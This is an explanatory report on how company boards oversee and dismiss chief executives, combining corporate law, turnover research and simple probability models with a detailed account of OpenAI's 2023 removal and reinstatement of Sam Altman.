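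A chief executive's duty of oversight covers the whole company, while other officers generally have to set up reporting and pass warnings upward within their own area (Washington Legal Foundation, 2023). This matters for boards because the officers legally required to report know far more than directors do. A chief safety officer at an AI developer who saw alarming test results might breach this duty by consciously failing to report them.

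Shareholders seldom win these cases. They must show bad faith, and the law firm Goodwin (2019) notes that a reporting system that worked badly is not enough. If they claim that someone ignored warnings, the failure to act must be "sustained, systemic or striking", according to the McDonald's ruling quoted by O'Melveny, another law firm. Directors who receive a report and discuss it usually avoid liability, even if they reach a foolish conclusion.

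A second obstacle is that the claim belongs to the company, so the board would normally decide whether to bring it. Shareholders who want to sue on the company's behalf without asking the board must first show that too many directors could not consider the matter impartially. At Blue Bell, the shareholder needed to cast doubt on the impartiality of eight directors, and the Court of Chancery counted seven. The Supreme Court added W.J. Rankin, a former finance chief who owed his career to the chief executive's father. The family had also led a campaign that raised more than $450,000 to name a university building after Rankin. Without those ties, the claim about three deaths might not have got past the first stage.

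The McDonald's case ended at this stage. On 1 March 2023 the judge dismissed the claims against the directors because the shareholders had not pleaded facts that supported bad faith, according to a second note on JD Supra. The same month he dismissed the claims against Fairhurst that had survived in January. The law firm Duane Morris attributes that dismissal to the rule about asking the board first. The officers' duty remained part of Delaware law, but the shareholders whose case had established it recovered nothing from that court.

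A court would have good reason to treat model safety as central to an AI developer that sells little besides access to its models. A board with no safety committee, no regular safety reports and no rule about urgent warnings would look a lot like Blue Bell's. However, directors who received a misleading two-page summary every quarter would have a reporting system, and the law would give outsiders little help in challenging it. Directors also owe the duty to the company and its shareholders, so outsiders harmed by a dangerous model could not sue over a breach. In 2023, OpenAI's controlling nonprofit had no shareholders who could have sued either.

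### What OpenAI's directors were told

Former OpenAI directors have described gaps in their knowledge that a working reporting system should have prevented. Helen Toner's account of learning about ChatGPT from Twitter has some support from Shivon Zilis, another former director. Zilis testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026 that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about ChatGPT's release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, so her testimony would be weaker on its own.

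Executives' silence about ChatGPT does not prove that they were concealing it from the board. OpenAI launched it as a research preview, and an executive who expected little interest might not have thought it worth a board discussion. But directors need to hear about such launches too, since executives can be wrong about which releases are minor. In a 2024 podcast interview, Toner made the more serious accusation that Sam Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, and that this left directors unable to judge how well those processes worked.

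Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave a possible example under oath. OpenAI had an internal safety board that reviewed new models before release. In a video deposition played at the trial on 6 May 2026, Murati said Altman had told her that the legal team had cleared a new model to skip this review. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026), citing The Verge, reports that she answered "no" when asked whether she believed he was telling the truth. Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel, and *Sam Altman vs Elon Musk* (Ratnam, 2026) reports that she found his account did not match Altman's.

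Altman rejected the wider charge of dishonesty, testifying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson", as CNA reported after the verdict. OpenAI's lead lawyer accused Musk's side of "character assassination". Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, said Altman had been honest in all his direct dealings with him, and the chairman, Bret Taylor, said Altman had been forthright about his conflicts of interest. OpenAI also argued that Musk was chiefly trying to damage a competitor of xAI, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. None of these replies addresses the specific claim about the legal team and the safety board.

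The jury rejected Musk's case because he had sued too late, so it did not settle the matter. Murati now runs a rival AI company, which gives her a reason to damage OpenAI. But she testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023 and had pressed the board to justify his dismissal more fully. That makes it less likely that she invented the episode to defend the directors' decision. The mismatch with Kwon's account does not rule out that Altman misunderstood the lawyers or that Murati misremembered a conversation.

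Murati's testimony shows how an internal check can fail, though it is not direct evidence that Altman misled the board, because he made the disputed statement to a fellow executive. The safety board could review only the models sent to it, and a claim that lawyers had exempted a model could stop that model from being sent. Murati was able to check the claim because she knew a review was due and could ask the lawyer concerned. Outside directors who did not know about the model would have had no reason to ask anyone.

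Other evidence from the trial suggests that criticism of Altman was slow to reach the board. In September 2022 Murati wrote a memo about problems with his leadership and recorded in its title that "only Sam had access to this". This may have been a sensible way to give a colleague feedback, but the board learned nothing from it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and board member, testified that he had collected examples of Altman's failings for more than a year. Adams and Ferreira noted that directors who work for a company can be valuable monitors because they know so much, but that their careers give them a reason to cooperate with the chief executive. Sutskever's seat allowed him to bring an insider's knowledge to the directors' decision in November 2023, though it had not led him to share that knowledge quickly.

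### Getting information past the chief executive

A board can weaken the chief executive's control over information by also getting it from other people. Suppose three people each have a 30 per cent chance of telling the directors about a safety problem, and each decides independently. The chance that at least one of them speaks is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. If all three had to report through a chief executive who had a 50 per cent chance of suppressing them all, the chance that the directors hear about the problem would fall to about 33 per cent. In practice, colleagues often know and fear the same things, so having three sources helps less than this calculation implies.

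The easiest way for directors to get information is through direct access to safety staff. They can meet the head of safety at fixed intervals with no other executive in the room. Holding these meetings every quarter avoids the suspicion that a specially called meeting would arouse. Directors can also choose which test reports to read in full, and require staff to send certain results to the board and the chief executive at the same time. If OpenAI had required a written opinion from the general counsel for every exemption from safety review, with a copy to the board, anyone who looked for the opinion would have discovered that a claim of legal clearance was false.

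Safety staff still depend on management for their budgets, promotions and jobs. Karnofsky found that employees held back from directors even when promised anonymity, and legal protection for whistleblowers covers only some of what they fear. A board can reduce the risk by reserving the right to approve the dismissal of the head of safety. Executives who can no longer hide test results may also order fewer tests or keep their doubts out of writing, which a board has less power to prevent. Adams and Ferreira deliberately left this problem out of their model by assuming that the chief executive can gather information at no cost.

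Internal audit is a more formal route, in which employees who report to the board examine whether a company's procedures work as management claims. In the common three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors promotes, the staff who build and run a product are the first line and manage its risks day to day. Risk, compliance and safety specialists are the second line, and they advise those staff and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors are the third line, and they have no results of their own to defend because they run none of the work they examine.

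Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, proposed this arrangement for AI companies in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2022) and developed its last part in *AGI Labs Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023). He wanted a team that was independent of senior management, continuously assessed how the company handled risk, and reported directly to the board. He expected this to give directors a more accurate picture of the dangers, and thought the team could also receive concerns from whistleblowers. He acknowledged that internal audit costs money and slows work down, that its value depends on the ability and courage of the auditors, and that there was little empirical evidence for the benefits he described.

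The disputed safety review at OpenAI shows what such a team could add. An auditor would list every model the company had released, compare the list with the safety board's records, and ask for the legal opinion behind each missing review. The auditor would not have to judge whether a model is dangerous or whether anyone is honest. The comparison would often come too late to prevent a release unless the auditors checked the paperwork beforehand, but executives who expected it would have less reason to rely on an exemption that nobody could document. The directors also need to protect the auditors, because if the chief executive can dismiss the head of audit or edit the team's reports, management again controls what the directors learn.

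Some developers had at least the formal arrangement by 2025. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published that February, placed its procedures for dangerous model capabilities under independent internal audit and board oversight. Alphabet and Meta had internal auditors who answered to board committees, as large listed companies usually do, but such a team can spend its time on accounts and privacy without ever examining a model evaluation. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks signatories to make someone responsible for assuring the board that their handling of severe risks is adequate, and gives a head of internal audit as an example. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains this provision, and Meta refused to sign. Signing commits a developer to the arrangement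 but does not show that auditors can read the raw test results or that their reports reach directors unedited.

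## When a board should dismiss a leader, and how often boards do

Directors who learn something worrying about a chief executive seldom learn enough to be certain. Dismissal is expensive, and the successor may be no better. Whether directors should act on a suspicion or wait depends on how likely the leader is to be unfit, how much harm an unfit leader would do, and how much the organisation would lose by changing leaders.

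### Updating a belief about a leader

Suppose a board thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its chief executive is unfit, meaning dishonest or reckless enough to do serious harm. It then sees a warning sign, such as a safety summary that does not match the test results behind it. In any year, an unfit leader has a 60 per cent chance of producing such a sign, and a fit leader has a 10 per cent chance, through haste or a misunderstanding. Of 1,000 chief executives like this one, 100 would be unfit, and 60 of those would show the sign. Of the 900 fit ones, 90 would show it. So 60 of the 150 who show the sign would be unfit, and the board should now think there is a 40 per cent chance that its chief executive is unfit.

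Each independent sign multiplies the odds that the leader is unfit by 0.6 ÷ 0.1, or 6. The odds start at 1 to 9, rise to 6 to 9 after one sign, and reach 36 to 9 after two, which is a probability of 80 per cent. If an unfit leader would do harm of 100 and a dismissal would do harm of 50, the board should dismiss the leader when the expected harm of keeping them, the probability times 100, is more than 50. That expected harm is 10 at the start, 40 after one sign and 80 after two, so the board should dismiss only after the second sign. The successor has the same initial 10 per cent chance of being unfit, which is an expected harm of 10. Subtracting this from 80 leaves 70, which is still more than 50.

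The jump to 80 per cent requires the two signs to be independent. Suppose the second sign is a complaint from another executive, and there is an even chance that this executive is only repeating what the first one said. Given the first sign, the second would then appear with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 if the leader is unfit, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 if the leader is fit. The second sign therefore multiplies the odds that the leader is unfit by about 1.45 instead of 6, and the board's belief reaches only 49 per cent, just below the threshold for dismissal. Directors who counted the complaints as independent would dismiss someone about as likely to be fit as unfit, so they need to ask each person how they know before adding up the complaints.

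A year without any sign should lower the directors' initial belief from 10 per cent to about 5, but only if they would have heard about a sign had there been one.

At an AI developer, the harm from an unfit leader might be 1,000 while the cost of replacing one stays at 50. A board that ignored the successor's own 10 per cent chance of being unfit would dismiss anyone whose chance was above 5 per cent, which includes every new appointee. Allowing for the successor raises the threshold to 15 per cent. One sign of unfitness is more than enough to cross it, yet 60 per cent of the leaders dismissed at that point would be fit. The board therefore has good reason to try something less disruptive first, such as an outside investigation while it delays the release.

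### The cost that boards act on

Researchers can run the same calculation backwards. A board that keeps a leader it thinks is 80 per cent likely to be unfit, when an unfit leader would do harm of 100, behaves as if dismissal cost more than 80. *Why are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (Taylor, 2010) applied this reasoning to American companies. In Taylor's model, a board gradually learns about a chief executive's ability from profits and other information, such as market share and how the executive spends their time. It dismisses the executive when a replacement looks better by more than the cost of change. Taylor then looked for the cost at which the model would produce as many dismissals as actually happened.

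Taylor's data covered departures between 1970 and 2006 at companies in Forbes magazine's annual executive pay lists, and he used newspaper reports to decide which departures were dismissals. Boards fired about 2 per cent of chief executives a year. To fit that rate, the average board had to behave as if replacing the chief executive cost shareholders at least $200 million. Taylor attributed most of this to entrenchment, by which he meant the burdens of a dismissal that fall on directors but not shareholders. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, his business school's journal, he gave a much larger estimate, saying that boards acted as if a dismissal cost $1.3 billion, of which severance, search fees and disruption made up only $300 million. The two figures do not conflict, because $200 million is a minimum, but they are far enough apart that neither should be treated as precise.

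Directors may hesitate to dismiss a chief executive because they like the person, dread the work of finding a replacement, or fear losing their own seats. Fortune's *Should more CEOs be fired?* (2011) gives the example of the computer maker HP, whose board forced out Mark Hurd over ethics violations. The next chief executive, with help from a new chairman, asked for directors willing to resign so that the two could rebuild the board with people they knew.

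Taylor's model predicts that boards would fire 13 per cent of chief executives a year if there were no entrenchment. Company value would rise by only 3 per cent and profitability by only 0.5 per cent, because bad leaders would still do damage before directors recognised them, each extra dismissal would have a cost, and boards already remove the very worst. *A Structural Estimation of the Cost of Suboptimal Matching* (Nickerson, 2013) puts the loss somewhat higher. It estimates that the cost of switching chief executives lowers the median company's value by 4.8 per cent, largely because companies keep managers who suit them badly.

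Taylor found almost no entrenchment in the larger half of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and suggested that directors there are more visible and care more about their reputations. Directors of the leading AI developers are at least as visible, but a director who wants a good reputation among investors may be quick to remove a chief executive who loses money and slow to remove one who takes profitable risks with other people's safety. Taylor also warned that shareholders might have chosen a friendly board to attract a talented chief executive who would otherwise go elsewhere. His model takes the board as given, so it cannot show whether that choice was a mistake.

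### How many departures are dismissals

Dismissals are hard to count because companies do not have to disclose why a chief executive left, and both sides usually prefer the departure to look voluntary. Studies that sort departures using press reports, the leader's age and the length of notice typically class 13 to 21 per cent as forced.

Jenter and Lewellen (2020), in *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, estimated how often chief executives leave because of poor performance without sorting individual departures by cause. They assumed that chief executives whose companies' shares do extremely well leave for unrelated reasons, such as age or illness, and that any higher rate of departure at weaker companies is due to the weaker performance. If *T* is the chance of leaving at a given level of performance and *O* is the chance among the top tenth of performers, the chance of leaving because of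 performance is (*T* − *O*) ÷ (1 − *O*). About 18.7 per cent of chief executives in the bottom tenth left each year, against 7.7 per cent in the top tenth, which gives an estimated 12 per cent chance of leaving because of performance in the bottom tenth.

The sample contained 2,727 departures from 2,977 American companies between 1993 and 2011. This method attributed 38 per cent of the departures to poor performance. A second method, which allowed for some performance-related departures even among strong performers, gave 55 per cent. Both figures include leaders who gave up the job without any pressure from the board, so they are not counts of dismissals. But they suggest that boards remove more leaders than the official reasons imply, and that Taylor's 2 per cent overstates how passive directors are.

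*CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* (2025), by the commercial research firm exechange, gives a more recent count. It covers the Russell 3000, an index of about 3,000 American companies. The firm scores each chief executive's departure on nine signs of pressure, including short notice, a weak share price and the lack of a stated reason, and treats a score of 8 or more as a forced exit. By that measure, companies in the index forced out 134 chief executives in 2024, or roughly 4.5 per cent.

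| Source | Companies and years | Share of departures | Rate per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taylor | Large American companies, 1970–2006 | 17% fired | About 2% |
| Jenter and Lewellen | 2,977 American companies, 1993–2011 | 38–55% due to poor performance | 4.4–6.4% |
| exechange | Russell 3000, 2024 | 41.6% forced | About 4.5% |

The rows measure different things, so they do not show that boards have become stricter. In exechange's series, the forced share was 18.7 per cent in 2017 and 39.8 per cent in 2025, but it varied a good deal in between. Russell Reynolds Associates' *Shorter Runways, Higher Stakes* (2026), a recruitment firm's report on large listed companies worldwide, found that departures of technology chief executives for any reason fell from a record 40 in 2024 to 20 in 2025. The drop may partly be chance, since it followed a record year. One of the firm's advisers said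 that many boards were reluctant to change leaders while capital was pouring in and everything was already moving fast. Those conditions are even more pronounced at AI developers.

Boards also seem to learn slowly. In a standard learning model, old and new evidence count equally, as the two warning signs did in the invented example. But Jenter and Lewellen found that departures depended on the last three or four years of performance and hardly at all on earlier years. Even after ten years, a chief executive's latest results affected the chance of leaving almost as much as they had at the start. Either directors never work out how good their chief executive is, or a leader who suits the company in one period may not suit it a few years later. If the second explanation is right, a long good record should reassure a board less than it appears to.

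### How success weakens the board

Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Weisbach offered a reason why removal might become harder the longer a leader stays. Their paper *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (1998) treats the membership of the board as something that the chief executive and the directors bargain over. The model runs as follows:

1. The board sees the chief executive's early results and updates its estimate of their ability.
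2. If a replacement looks better, the board makes the change.
3. Otherwise the two sides bargain over the chief executive's pay and over who will fill the empty board seats.
4. The new board decides how closely to monitor. More independent directors monitor harder.
5. If monitoring turns up bad enough news, the board dismisses the chief executive.

The chief executive's power in step 3 comes from being hard to replace. Suppose a replacement would be worth 100 to the company and the current chief executive, after several good years, looks worth 130. The company would lose 30 if the chief executive left. The chief executive can ask for some of that 30 as pay and some as friendlier directors, who make the job more secure. The board has little reason to refuse, because close monitoring seems less necessary for someone who has done well. After bad results, the board has the stronger bargaining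 position and can add independent members.

The effect shows up when new evidence arrives. In the earlier example, the board dismissed the leader after two warning signs because its belief of 80 per cent was above the threshold of 50. A friendlier board that finds the confrontation more painful might act as if the threshold were 90. It would then keep the same leader at 80 per cent and wait for a third sign, which would take its belief to 96. Nobody has broken a rule, and each appointment may have looked sensible at the time. Holden Karnofsky's advice that directors should not defer to the chief executive on who joins the board is a defence against this kind of bargain, though founders with enough votes do not need one.

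The evidence for the model is mixed. *CEO-Board Dynamics*, a study covering some ninety years of American boards, found that boards became less independent as a chief executive's tenure lengthened, especially after good performance, but the change was small. Researchers had also pointed out that dismissals become much rarer with time in office. In Jenter and Lewellen's data, forced departures fell from 4.6 per cent a year in a chief executive's second year to 1.0 per cent from the seventeenth year onwards. But departures caused by poor performance fell only from 7.0 to 5.3 per cent. Much of the apparent entrenchment arises because the usual rules for classifying departures count an older leader's as retirement. The model still describes a real temptation for boards, but the average board seems to give in to it less than the early figures suggested.

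### The threat of dismissal and its use

A board's power to remove a leader can change the leader's conduct even if the board never uses it. Suppose a chief executive would gain 10 by hiding bad test results and lose 50 if dismissed. The expected loss from hiding them is 50 × *d* × *r*, where *d* is the chance that overseers detect the concealment and *r* is the chance that a removal then holds. The chief executive will report the results if this loss is more than 10. If *d* and *r* are both 0.5, the expected loss is 12.5, so the chief executive reports the results. If *d* rises to 0.9 but *r* falls to 0.2, the expected loss is only 9, and the chief executive hides them.

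The first of these boards never has to dismiss anyone for concealment, while the second dismisses 18 per cent of the chief executives who try it. The board that dismisses more people therefore has the weaker threat. A low dismissal rate can mean that leaders behave well because they fear the board, or that they have no reason to fear it, and a count of departures cannot show which. Taylor's model does not capture this difference, because it treats dismissal as a way to replace people of low ability, and the threat of dismissal does not make anyone more able.

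Chief executives seem to take the risk seriously. Taylor cites research showing that dismissed chief executives who go on to lead another company run one that is 90 per cent smaller. Peters and Wagner (2008), in *The executive turnover risk premium*, found that at the largest American companies each extra percentage point of dismissal risk is associated with $40,000 to $90,000 more in pay. If that relation held over a much wider range, raising the risk from Taylor's 2 per cent to his 13 per cent would add between $440,000 and $990,000 to a chief executive's pay, which is small compared with the value of a large company.

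The threat of dismissal works only if a leader's conduct affects whether they are dismissed. In *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation*, Jenter and Kanaan studied 875 forced departures between 1993 and 2009 and found that boards were more likely to fire chief executives after their whole industry did badly, which was mostly outside the executives' control. In an earlier version with fewer years of data, they estimated that a fall in industry performance from the 75th percentile to the 25th raised the chance of dismissal by about half. A leader who expects to lose the job in a downturn anyway has less to lose by hiding something. A failed dismissal, such as OpenAI's in 2023, can also weaken the threat if it shows later leaders that the board cannot enforce its decision.

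### Does the threat make leaders short-sighted?

Leaders who may be gone in five years have less reason to care about results that take five years to arrive. Suppose one project earns 5 now, while another costs 2 now and earns 12 in five years, and the chief executive counts only what arrives while they are still in the job. If their chance of dismissal is 2 per cent each year, they have a 90 per cent chance of lasting five years, so they value the second project at about 8.8 and choose it. If the chance of dismissal is 13 per cent, they have an even chance of lasting, so they value the second project at about 4 and choose the first.

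Taylor similarly worried that boards which fire too quickly would discourage talented people from taking the job and make those who do take it less willing to run risks. *CEO job security and risk-taking* found some support for the second concern, as companies whose chief executives had more secure jobs also had more volatile share prices. Boards also appear to decide sooner now. Russell Reynolds Associates found that 79 per cent more chief executives left after 30 to 36 months in 2025 than in 2024.

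The objection is strongest against boards that judge a leader by recent financial results. Such a board might give an AI developer's chief executive no credit for spending heavily on safety research until the research produced results, and the chief executive might release a model early to raise that year's revenue. A board that dismissed leaders for hiding test results, but not for a disappointing year, would not give them this reason to hurry. Directors can make the grounds for dismissal clearer by writing them down in advance. The threat of dismissal is also partly meant to reduce risk-taking when the risks fall on outsiders. But a chief executive who fears dismissal may also delay models that are safe and useful.

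### Why share prices are a poor guide to safety or honesty

Nearly all of the evidence on whether boards dismiss the right people measures leaders' performance by profits or share prices. A share price reflects what investors expect to gain or lose, so a release worth 60 to shareholders and −300 to everyone together would raise it, and a board that followed the price would reward the chief executive. Investors also react only to what they know, and worrying test results at an AI developer may never become public. Jenter and Lewellen point out that the price is flawed even as a measure of shareholders' interests, because investors who expect a dismissal start pricing in the successor, which can hold up the shares of a failing leader's company.

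Financial results arrive often, but severe accidents are rare, so a clean record is weak evidence that a leader is careful. Suppose a reckless chief executive runs a 2 per cent risk of a catastrophe each year and a careful one runs a 0.1 per cent risk. The reckless one still has an 82 per cent chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe. A board that initially saw a 10 per cent chance that its leader was reckless should lower that estimate only to about 8.4 per cent after ten clean years. It would learn far more by checking how the leader makes decisions, for instance whether releases went ahead before the safety tests were finished.

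Boards have little practice in dismissing leaders on such grounds. Of the 2,705 departures it examined between 2017 and 2025, exechange linked 44 to alleged misconduct of any kind, including affairs with employees and rudeness, and only 4 to a breach of fiduciary duty. Departures over misconduct may be increasing. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 17 over alleged professional misconduct in the first nine months of 2026, against 5 in 2025 and 8 in 2024 (Ewen, 2026, *CEO exits due to misconduct have doubled compared to 2024*). These cases are too few to show whether boards judge honesty well, and the counts would miss any case in which the board believed a dishonest leader.

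A single piece of evidence about honesty can be much stronger than a year of poor returns. If 30 per cent of dishonest chief executives would leave a documented false statement about a safety test, and 1 per cent of honest ones would, then finding such a statement would raise a board's estimate of the chance that its chief executive is dishonest from 10 per cent to 77 per cent. Without a document, directors usually have to rely on the accounts of a few senior colleagues. These colleagues work together and may have discussed what happened, so the second account may add much less than the first.

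## The dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023

OpenAI's directors relied heavily on accounts from two senior colleagues when they dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023. Four days later the board agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats. An outside review later confirmed that the directors had been entitled to dismiss him, although they had been unable to make the dismissal last.

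### Formal and effective authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) attributes the gap between formal authority and real authority, meaning effective control over decisions, to differences in information. A principal with formal authority can always overrule an agent, but a poorly informed principal will usually approve the agent's proposal for fear of choosing something worse.

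In their model, the principal and the agent each investigate the possible projects, and each learns either everything about them or nothing. If the principal has a 20 per cent chance of learning the facts and the agent a 90 per cent chance, the principal decides 20 per cent of the time. The agent effectively decides in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent of cases, and in the other 8 per cent neither knows enough to choose.

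This fits OpenAI's board before the dismissal fairly well. Helen Toner, a director, testified that she had grown used to the board not being informed about things, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. But it doesn't explain why the dismissal failed, because the directors did gather information and overrule Altman.

Herbert Simon's 1951 idea, which Aghion and Tirole quote, fits the dismissal better. He wrote that workers accept a boss's authority only over choices within their "area of acceptance". The main version of Aghion and Tirole's model doesn't need this limit, because the superior's choice never leaves the subordinate worse off than if nothing had happened. They add that the right to quit becomes important once a superior's choice can impose a large loss on the subordinate. Almost all of OpenAI's staff said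 they would quit.

### The board and its evidence

In 2023 a nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., governed all of OpenAI's activities. Its independent directors held no shares in the business, according to OpenAI's (2023) announcement of Altman's departure. Microsoft had invested $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

The board had six directors. Altman ran the business with Greg Brockman, who was both the company's president and the board's chairman, and Ilya Sutskever was its chief scientist. The three independent directors were Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. A majority required four votes, so the other four directors all had to agree to pass anything that Altman and Brockman opposed.

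Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. In sworn testimony from October 2025, reposted as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he said he had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". That happened after several directors left in quick succession. He then told the independent directors about his concerns, and one of them, probably D'Angelo, asked for supporting screenshots.

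Sutskever sent the three independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He sent it in a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away.

Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. The memo claimed that the startup investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out of an earlier job for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He also did not speak to Jason Kwon about the disputed safety review, or to several others whom the memo named as witnesses. When asked why not, he said it had not occurred to him. He said he had since learned how important firsthand knowledge is in such matters.

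The directors therefore had less evidence than the length of the memo suggested. The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that Murati and Sutskever had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", so their accounts were not independent. But Murati stood by the substance of her complaints in 2026, testifying that Altman would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite" to another, as Khaleej Times reported.

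The directors also had evidence of their own. Toner testified that they acted on a pattern of behaviour rather than a single cause. The pattern concerned Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to board oversight, according to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. McCauley testified that Altman was not forthcoming enough for such an unusual structure to work. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* adds that Altman misled another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner off the board. The directors could check an incident like this by talking to each other, which makes it better evidence than anything that reached them through Murati.

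In October 2023, OpenAI director Helen Toner published an article that criticised the company and, as fellow director Ilya Sutskever remembered it, praised its competitor Anthropic. He thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he supported removing her. A few weeks later, they both voted to dismiss Altman.

### From the vote to Altman's return

On Thursday 16 November, Toner, Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). The public announcement the next day said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman and board member, but expected him to stay on as an executive.

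Brockman resigned within hours, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman out as OpenAI CEO* (2023). SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that three senior researchers also left that day: Jakub Pachocki, the director of research; Aleksander Madry, who led a team evaluating risks from AI; and Szymon Sidor.

Over the weekend the directors discussed Altman's possible return and looked for alternatives. Sutskever recalled a proposal for OpenAI to merge with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge of the combined company. He was "very unhappy" about it, but remembered the other directors as more supportive, especially Toner. The talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

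By Sunday night the directors had publicly reaffirmed their decision. They replaced Murati, who by then was working to bring Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning. She told him that the board was convinced he had to go. He offered to walk away if that would help.

Microsoft then announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered jobs to all OpenAI employees. More than 750 of them signed a letter threatening to quit and join the new Microsoft group, according to Field. Good Morning America puts the staff at about 800, so roughly 94 per cent signed. The letter called on the board to resign and bring Altman back. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever signed too.

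The board agreed on Tuesday 21 November to rehire Altman and Brockman. In a message to staff that OpenAI published, Altman named a new board of three: Bret Taylor as chairman, the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo, the only director to keep his seat. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board. The three researchers came back, and Altman wrote that the company had not lost any employees.

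### The outside review and Altman's account

Taylor and Summers oversaw a review of these events and chose the law firm WilmerHale to carry it out. The firm conducted dozens of interviews and read more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings, but not the report itself.

WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It criticised them for hurrying, giving important stakeholders no notice, making no full inquiry and allowing Altman no chance to answer their concerns. The directors had expected the dismissal to ease problems among the managers and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. According to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024), Taylor told reporters that the review had also concluded that the directors acted in good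 faith.

The review attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust and said that it did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. Toner's complaint that Altman had misinformed the board about safety processes can be consistent with this finding, because directors can stop believing what a chief executive tells them about safety procedures without thinking that any particular product is dangerous. WilmerHale also concluded that the public announcement gave the board's reasons accurately, meaning that the directors did believe Altman had not been candid with them. The published summary does not say whether they were right.

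One obvious weakness of the review is that Taylor and Summers joined the board as part of the settlement that brought Altman back, so they had a reason to want the matter closed. When OpenAI's lawyer asked, Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence. But the full report remains private, so outsiders cannot judge how WilmerHale weighed the evidence. The board endorsed the decision to rehire Altman and restored his board seat.

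In May 2026, Altman told the jury in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, "I was not trying to deceive the board" (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). He spoke of "misunderstandings", criticised how the directors had handled his removal, and called the episode an "incredible betrayal". His criticism of the process agrees with WilmerHale's findings. If the directors had put their examples to him before removing him, they would have learned whether he had a good answer to any of them.

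OpenAI's lawyers also reminded the jury that the vast majority of staff had signed the letter in Altman's favour. The letter is good evidence that staff wanted him back, but most signatories could not have known what he told the directors, so it is weak evidence of whether he was honest with them. CNA reported that Murati, the first to sign, was asked at the trial whether she had thought Altman honest by the autumn of 2023, and answered "Not always".

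### Why the dismissal failed

Poor preparation is the best documented of the rival explanations. Sutskever agreed with WilmerHale that the process was rushed, which he attributed to the directors' inexperience in board matters. He had expected employees not "to feel strongly either way". *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026) reports that trial testimony blamed bad legal advice, but that experts thought poor governance was the more likely cause.

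The directors' most damaging mistake was probably announcing Murati as interim chief executive without making sure that she would defend their decision. According to Field, Toner testified that Murati did not want the job unless the board could "legitimize" the dismissal, and that she never told her own team how much she had influenced the directors in their conversations. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati had a reasonable case for waiting, since the directors had not given staff an explanation that she could defend, but she had supplied much of the evidence herself.

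The directors had some reason for secrecy. They needed every vote they had, and if Sutskever was right about Altman, warning him would have given him time to win over a director. But they could have kept the secret until the vote and still drafted a fuller statement with two or three examples, secured a successor who would stand behind it, and told Microsoft shortly before the announcement.

Money is a second explanation. TIME notes that staff held valuable equity and that the dismissal seemed likely to sink a valuation of more than $80 billion. Press reports at the time also described a pending sale of some employee shares to outside investors, and employees would lose cash they expected soon if it collapsed. The motive is plausible, but the trial testimony came mostly from leaders and is limited evidence of what ordinary employees were thinking. Sutskever, who valued his stake at about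 $7 billion in 2026, denied worrying about losing his equity that weekend.

Concern for their shares would also have given employees a reason not to carry out their threat to resign. Someone who cared only about the value of OpenAI stock would sign a letter that might restore it, but would be reluctant to resign and make the stock worthless. Equity is therefore a better explanation of why employees signed than a guide to how many would have left.

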